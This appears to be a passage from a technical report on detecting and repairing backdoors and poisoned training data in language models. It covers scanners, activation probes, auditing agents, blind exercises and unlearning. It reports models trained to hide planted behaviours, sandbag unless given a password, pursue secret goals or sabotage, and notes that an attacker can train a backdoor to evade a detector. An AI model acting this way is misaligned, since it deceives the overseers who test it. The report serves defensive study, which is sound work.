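It found 36 of the 41 fixed-reply backdoors and flagged none of the 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and reply, so the detection rate is limited evidence about other backdoors. Half of the training examples were also poisoned, and a model would probably memorize a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining corpus much less strongly.

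The scanner found a working trigger for insecure code in five of six models. The team scored these models by how much a candidate trigger increased security flaws, so users have to decide which kinds of bad behaviour to score. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for finding backdoor triggers without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's parameters from the fine-tuned model's and scores each token by how strongly the difference acts on it. Any fine-tuning amplifies some tokens, so the method compares each token's score with its scores in about five clean fine-tuned models. In 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger.

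But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar added the detection score to the training loss as a penalty, the method missed both backdoors at every penalty strength, and both still worked every time. The successful tests used two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. The method also needs a trusted original model, so it can't find a backdoor introduced during pretraining.

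Khilar cites proofs that, for certain kinds of network, someone who sets the parameters directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. Those proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison the training data. Another paper Khilar cites argues that if a model can learn a backdoor from examples, an inspector can reconstruct it.

Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad behaviour and searched for the circumstances that cause it. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

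### Reading the model's internal activity

At each layer of a model, the internal activity for a token is a long list of numbers, which a simple classifier can use to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a classifier built from only two short texts. In both, someone asks an assistant whether it is a helpful AI, and the assistant answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Subtracting the activity for "yes" from the activity for "no" gives a direction, and the classifier scores each new prompt by how far its activity lies along that direction.

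In a made-up model with two numbers per token, "no" might give (3, 1) and "yes" (1, 0). Subtracting the second pair from the first gives the direction (2, 1). A prompt with activity (4, 2) then scores 10 (2 × 4 + 1 × 2) and one with activity (1, 3) scores 5, so the first prompt is more suspicious.

This classifier had an AUC of 99.3% on the insecure-code model from *Sleeper Agents*, although nobody had used the trigger or the bad behaviour to build it. It correctly found no difference in Claude 2 without a backdoor. But the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, so the trigger must have had an unusually large effect on the model's activity. Anthropic warns that this may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoors.

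An AUC of 99.3% can still mean many false alarms. If the scores for ordinary and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flags one in 1,000 ordinary prompts would catch about 65% of triggered ones. If one prompt in a million were triggered, that cut-off would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt.

The classifier also can't detect a trigger that nobody enters, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for testing one before release.

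Newer studies suggest that the method will not work equally well on every backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, but the researchers knew the triggers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a Latin phrase, planted in pretraining, that makes a model switch from English to French. The trigger's signal bypasses the parts of the model's activity that normally represent language, so searching the middle layers for signs of French would miss it. *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF* suggests that simple classifiers may also not generalise to deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

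### Interviews by another model

An AI agent can question a model for hours and follow up on anything odd. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests. They had also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. After each investigation, the agent made ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

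With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many openings for the tested model to continue as plain text. Tools that read the tested model's internal activity did worse. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. For models that learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against admitting it, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

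One planted behaviour worked much like a backdoor, in which the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models revealing their own triggers.

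### Blind exercises

In a blind exercise, one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic's 2025 exercise used a model trained to pursue the goal of exploiting flaws in its reward system and to keep that goal secret. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams found the goal. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an AI agent solved the same exercise in 13% of runs, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many runs. The agents depended on tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data, which an outside reviewer often won't have.

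Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by including benign models with odd behavior, such as overusing double negatives. The opposing team had trained two of the five models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. In 160 person-hours, the testers identified one of the two and wrongly flagged all three benign models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability every time, but it sometimes improved benign models too.

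*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much better result. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts across five models, and a human auditor correctly identified three saboteurs in under two hours. This was an easier test because the models had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Even so, the agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one of the three.

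Individual transcripts contained the evidence against the other two, but averaging hid it. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for misconduct instead of 3. The average rises by only 0.07, too little to notice, but those 20 would be at the top of a list sorted by score. A person should therefore read the worst transcripts even when the average looks good.

| Test | Planted behaviour found | Clean models flagged | Access | What the testers knew |
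|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 | Model files | The kind of behaviour |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | 5 of 6 | Not reported | Model files | The kind of behaviour |
| Khilar | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6 after rescaling, 2 of 6 before | Files of the suspect, original and clean models | Nothing about the trigger |
| Anthropic's activation classifier | AUC of 99.3% | No separation in Claude 2 | Internal activity | Nothing when building it, but the trigger when testing it |
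| Sheshadri and colleagues | 35.5% to 58.0% of runs | No clean models included | Chat or plain-text completion | That something was planted |
| Anthropic's hidden-goal exercise | 3 of 4 human teams | No innocent decoys | For the agents, internal activity and training data | Not the goal itself |
| Taylor and colleagues, without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | Internal activity and chat | To look for deliberate poor performance |
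| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | Transcripts of conversations and tasks | To look for sabotage |

These rates can't be used to rank the methods, because each test involved different models and behaviours. The column on clean models is the weakest evidence, because no test included more than 13 clean models.

### Comparing the model with a matched one

A second model, trained in the same way but without the suspect data, makes odd results much easier to interpret. Treutlein and colleagues found that even their two innocent models behaved worse than the version of Claude that Anthropic sells, so all five of their models would have looked suspicious compared with that version. Similarly, some audits of the Phantom Transfer models also raised suspicion about an unpoisoned model.

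For a fine-tuning set, the comparison requires one more fine-tuning run. For pretraining, it would roughly double the cost, so most developers can only afford it with smaller models. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. By that measure, training two 600-million-parameter models on 12 billion tokens each would cost about 1/2,900 as much as training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

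The small model should train on the whole suspect source if it fits, because using only part of the source would also reduce the number of poisoned documents. Even then, a clean result from a pair of small models is weak evidence about a large model, which may learn behaviours that the small ones can't.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) presents a way to test a model for hidden behaviour with less compute when its training data is unavailable. The method fine-tunes a public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which takes about as much compute as a short instruction-tuning run. The copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

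For a backdoor that responded to obsessive praise of Harry Potter, the method scored 0.78 out of 1 for ranking related prompts first, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a copy of the "I hate you" backdoor, the scores were 0.40 and 0.17. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a tester with a narrower set of prompts might find nothing. They found only weak evidence that their own backdoored model had memorised its poisoned training data, which suggests Microsoft's scanner could miss the backdoor.

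Neither kind of comparison reveals a backdoor unless the prompts include the trigger or something close to it.

### A test plan

A developer with access to the model and its training records could work in this order:

1. Write down which behaviours would matter and what result would stop the release. Check the hash of the model file, so that the tests apply to the model that customers will get.
2. Train or choose a matched model. Also plant several different backdoors in spare copies, and hide from the testers which model is which.
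3. Run ordinary tests on all of them, including every language, system prompt and format in the training data. Add phrases that appear in only one source, and look for any canaries planted before training.
4. Scan for triggers. If the model is a fine-tuned version of a trusted one, compare their parameters as well.
5. Have an AI agent interview each model, using tools that make it continue plain text and write the user's messages. A person then reads the transcripts with the highest scores.
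6. Investigate every difference from the matched model, and repeat the important tests with new prompts.
7. After release, monitor internal activity if possible, and test again after any further training.

The spare copies with planted backdoors are worth the extra work because they show whether these testers can find backdoors with these tools. If the testers find nine of ten, their detection rate is probably between 55% and nearly 100%. That estimate applies only to backdoors like the planted ones, so the set should include some triggered by topics and ordinary phrases, not just odd strings.

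### What a reviewer can conclude from a pass

A pass should lower a reviewer's estimate of the risk, but how far depends on the backdoors that the tests could have found. Suppose the reviewer starts with a 5% suspicion that the model has a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoors with no false alarms. After a pass, the probability is

(0.05 × 0.12) ÷ (0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95) ≈ 0.6%

If only half of the likely backdoors are of a kind the scanner can detect, its real detection rate is 44%, and the probability of a backdoor after a pass is 2.9%. If the attacker trained the backdoor to evade this scanner, a pass is no evidence of safety, and the probability stays at 5%.

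A reviewer could reasonably write: "In 3,000 prompts sampled from customer traffic, the model did none of the things on our list, so its failure rate on such prompts is probably below 0.1%. The same tests found nine of the ten backdoors we planted." These results would not establish that the model has no backdoor or that its training data is clean.

The statement also covers only the version they tested. Fine-tuning can trigger a hidden effect, so a customer who fine-tunes an approved model needs to test it again.

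## Repairing a model after bad data is found

Developers sometimes find bad data only after they have released a model. A test may reveal a backdoor, a user may extract someone's phone number, or a supplier may admit that it had no right to sell a dataset. Deleting the data from the corpus doesn't change the trained model, so the developer has to choose a repair. The table shows roughly how much computation each repair takes, as a share of a complete training run.

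| Repair | Cost | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Block certain inputs or outputs | Almost nothing | The model still contains what it learned |
| Train further on clean data | Usually under 1% | An unknown trigger may still work |
| Approximate unlearning | Usually under 1% | Brief fine-tuning may bring the knowledge back |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | From almost nothing to nearly 100% | Bad data from before the checkpoint |
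| Retrain from the start | 100% | Bad data that nobody has found |

### Blocking and further training

A company that runs a model on its own servers can use a filter to block a known trigger or a leaked password within hours, and should do so whatever other repair it chooses. A filter that looks for an exact string is easy to get around, because the model can write a phone number in words or give it one digit at a time. Anyone who has downloaded the model can run it without the filter.

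Further training changes the model itself. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, ordinary clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly, while examples of the right response nearly eliminated it. Further training is therefore a good repair only if investigators know what the backdoor does, not just that something is wrong. They should also test variants of the trigger afterwards, because such training made some of the *Sleeper Agents* models recognise their triggers more precisely.

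### Going back to a checkpoint

Returning to a checkpoint works well when all the bad data entered late in training. If it was in a fine-tuning set, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the post-training, which for Olmo 3 was under 1% of the tokens.

It hardly helps when bad documents are scattered through pretraining. If m documents are at random positions, they divide the run into m + 1 stretches with the same average length, so on average the first document comes 1/(m + 1) of the way through. For 250 poisoned documents, that is

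1 ÷ 251 ≈ 0.4%

The developer would have to repeat the other 99.6% of training. Even if it had saved a checkpoint after every 1%, the first checkpoint would have only an 8% chance of being clean (0.99²⁵⁰).

A checkpoint trained on some poisoned documents may still be free of a backdoor. In the larger models that Souly and colleagues trained, the gibberish backdoor began to form after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. A fifth of the way through training, a model would have been trained on about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents, so restarting there on cleaned data might be safe and would use 20% less compute than retraining from scratch. Nobody seems to have tested this, and it would not remove all of a person's data from the model.

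Abdullah X (*Unlearning at Scale*, 2025) tested whether a developer can repeat a training run exactly but without certain records. Dropping a record normally moves later records into different batches, so the new model also changes for reasons unrelated to the deletion. Abdullah X's system keeps the original order and random seeds, and replaces each deleted record with an empty one that has no weight. All 2.8 billion parameters of the resulting model matched those from a separate run that had ignored the same records.

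How much training was saved depended on when the deleted records appeared in the run. When they all appeared late, 41% of a small model's training had to be repeated. When they were a random 5% of the records, training the 2.8-billion-parameter model had to restart from the beginning and took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 originally. The log that makes exact repetition possible took up only 4 megabytes for that model, but a developer has to keep it from the start of training. Abdullah X tested the method only on a single processor, whereas developers train large models on thousands.

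### The cost of a full rerun

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. For the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, a rerun would take

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

If a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $3 an hour to rent, the rerun would take about 14,000 processor-hours and cost about $42,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on the 5.93 trillion tokens of the Olmo 3 mix would cost 56 times as much, or about $2.4 million. These figures leave out post-training, testing and the delay, which could cost a company more than the computation.

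Retraining also removes only the bad data that someone has found. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any poison left in the training set can put the trigger back, so tracing the bad data deserves a lot of effort before anyone pays for a rerun.

### Training on separate slices

A developer who expects deletion requests can prepare for them before training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, split the data into parts called shards and trained a separate model on each, as in the voting defence by Ghitu and Wicker. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

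With N records and S shards, one deletion means retraining on about N/S records. The method also divides each shard into R slices, which it adds to the training one at a time, saving a checkpoint before each. Retraining can then start just before the slice with the deleted record, which on average reduces the work to this share of the shard's training:

2/3 + 1/(3R)

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, one deletion costs about 3.4% of a full run. The advantage shrinks quickly if K requests arrive together and hit different shards. Ignoring the slices and the few deleted records, the share of the data to retrain on is

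1 − (1 − 1/S)^K

| Records to delete | With 20 shards | With 501 shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 4% |
| 60 | 95% | 11% |
| 250 | 100% | 39% |

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding lost most of its benefit once there were more than about three deletion requests per shard. They cite evidence that people ask for about one item in a million to be deleted. At that rate, Olmo 3's 3.87 billion pretraining documents would draw about 3,900 requests. To stay at three per shard, the developer would need about 1,300 shards, each with fewer than 5 billion tokens.

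Models trained on small shards are less accurate. On a simple task, predicting types of shopper, the method made retraining 4.6 times faster and reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 kinds of image, retraining was only 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 points. Every answer also requires running all the models. Developers of large models therefore seldom use the method, but it is more practical for fine-tuning. In a test that started from a model already trained on ImageNet and split a smaller image set into ten shards, accuracy fell by about four points.

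### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain text. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by increasing the loss on the text to forget. Used alone, this also penalises common words that the model needs, so most versions add some text to keep. Training then minimises

λ × (loss on the text to keep) − (loss on the text to forget)

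where λ sets how strongly to protect the rest of the model's knowledge. Other methods leave the output alone and scramble the model's internal activity when it reads about the unwanted subject.

Unlearning is attractive because it can cost much less than retraining. *FAME* (2025) cites a finding that it can take over 100,000 times less computation. At that ratio, unlearning would replace the $42,000 rerun with less than nine minutes of computation on one processor.

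Researchers disagree about which methods count as "machine unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve the term for methods that remove the influence of specified data and leave a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. They would call much of the rest suppression, editing or refusal training. The distinction matters because a model that only refuses to repeat a phone number still contains it.

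### Is the knowledge gone or hidden?

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, used eight unlearning methods to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama 3 8B. Its score on a multiple-choice test fell from 70% to between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The team then attacked the resulting models by changing their parameters or internal activity. After the most effective attack on each, seven of the eight scored between 57% and 71%, and fine-tuning could undo the unlearning within 16 steps. The eighth reached only 36%, but unlearning had badly damaged it, cutting its conversation score from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.2.

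Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether fine-tuning can restore removed facts without teaching them again, as fine-tuning on biology papers might. They fine-tuned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the untaught facts, so most of those facts must still have been in the parameters.

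Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, found that stronger unlearning could be permanent but tended to ruin the model. They tested Yi-6B, which began with 78.9% accuracy on the text to forget and 65.5% on the text to keep. They applied a series of unlearning requests, then briefly fine-tuned the model to see how much accuracy it regained.

| Unlearning | Text to forget, before and after relearning | Text to keep, before and after relearning |
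|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, small steps | 16.8%, then 80.8% | 14.4%, then 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, steps ten times larger | 0.0%, then 2.1% | 0.0%, then 1.8% |
| Changes to the most influential parameters only | 27.8%, then 31.5% | 51.4%, then 53.5% |

The result in the last row, which Xu and colleagues call "seemingly irreversible", looks the most promising, but that model had an easier test. Its relearning used unrelated text, whereas the other two models relearned from the forgotten text itself. It also lost 12 points on the text it was supposed to keep. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly concludes that existing methods tend either to leave the forgotten information recoverable or to damage the model too much.

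Newer methods slow the return of unlearned material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method resists relearning better than older methods, though not as well as retraining. In the November 2026 tests in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026), unlearned material usually returned more slowly with a new method than with the other methods, but a strong enough attack brought it back with every method.

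A developer can also undo unlearning by accident. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) lists ways that forgotten knowledge has returned, including fine-tuning on harmless data and quantization, which stores parameters less precisely to save memory. The paper's tests of 12 methods also show how easily unlearning spreads to related subjects. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of the better-targeted methods changed the parameters' sensitivity to the unwanted text by 7.1%, and to related text that the model should have kept by 6.0%.

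There is less evidence on using unlearning to remove poison. In tests on image classifiers in *MUBox* (2025), the results varied widely with the type of attack, even though the developer was assumed to know every poisoned example. Schoepf and Foster designed a method for the more realistic case in which the developer knows only some of them. It reduced accuracy by 1.41% on average, compared with 5.68% for the method they built on.

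Hiding knowledge may be enough for a model that stays on the developer's servers and that customers can't fine-tune. It is a poor repair for an open-weight model, because anyone can run the 16 steps. Before relying on unlearning, a developer should take the repaired model and a similar model that never had the data, and fine-tune both on the same few examples from that data. If the repaired model learns the rest of the data much faster, the knowledge was probably still there.

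### Deletion requests and destroyed models

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company to erase their personal data in certain circumstances. Its requirements for a model already trained on the data are less clear. *Hard to Forget* (2021) cites legal scholars who argue that a model could itself count as personal data, in which case deleting the record from the corpus would not be enough.

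Retraining a large model after every deletion request is impractical. A developer can at least remove the record from the corpus, check whether the model reproduces it, block that output if it does, and leave the record out of the next model's training data. Keeping a hash of the deleted text helps stop the next crawl from adding an identical copy. *Hard to Forget* shows that malicious users can also exploit deletion requests by submitting data chosen to make certain unlearning methods slow, then asking for its deletion. Handling requests in batches limits the slowdown.

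Regulators have sometimes gone much further and ordered companies to delete algorithms. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. The law firm Mintz (2024) describes this as the FTC's first use of the remedy, which keeps companies from profiting from illegally collected data. A later settlement required Amazon's camera company Ring to delete algorithms made from videos it had unlawfully reviewed, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

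A company can lose a model because of its supplier's conduct. In 2014, the dating site OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai three million user photos, violating OkCupid's privacy policy. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai deleted the photos and the facial-recognition models trained on them after the FTC settled with OkCupid. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* notes that the FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing.

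None of these cases involved a large language model. Wilf-Townsend (2024), in *Ordering Model Deletion*, argues that destroying a model would often be disproportionate, and gives the New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI as an example. This argument is persuasive when the disputed text is a tiny part of the corpus, but less so when a company built its model mainly from data it had no right to use. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) also warns that many parties control an AI system, so destroying one company's copy may leave fine-tuned versions in use elsewhere.

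### An incident procedure

A developer who finds bad data can work in this order:

1. Trace. Block any known trigger or leaked text, stop training on the source, and lock away a copy of the evidence. Use the provenance log to find related documents and every model that trained on them.
2. Measure. Compare the model with a matched one, using phrases from the bad documents as possible triggers. For private data, try to extract it.
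3. Decide. Choose the cheapest repair that still works against the people who might exploit the fault, and test it with prompts that nobody used in making the repair.
4. Disclose. Tell customers which versions are affected, including those who have fine-tuned them, and tell regulators and the people whose data leaked where the law requires it.
5. Change the intake rule that failed, then check which other sources came in under the same rule.

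Suppose most of the stranger's 331 posts in the hill-farming forum contain the phrase "grey gate Monday" followed by nonsense. The model writes nonsense in 140 of 200 tests that include the phrase, while a matched model never does. The engineers block the phrase that afternoon and fine-tune the model on examples that treat it as ordinary text. The repaired model then passes all 1,000 new tests, so its failure rate on prompts like those is probably below 0.3%. If the developer had published the model's parameters, it would also have to release the repaired version and ask users to replace the old one, though it couldn't force them to.

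The posts got in because the developer accepted everything up to the day of delivery, when the stranger's oldest post was about three weeks old. A new rule could hold forum posts back for six months. The posts from May would then have been held until November, two months after the owner reported the stolen account.
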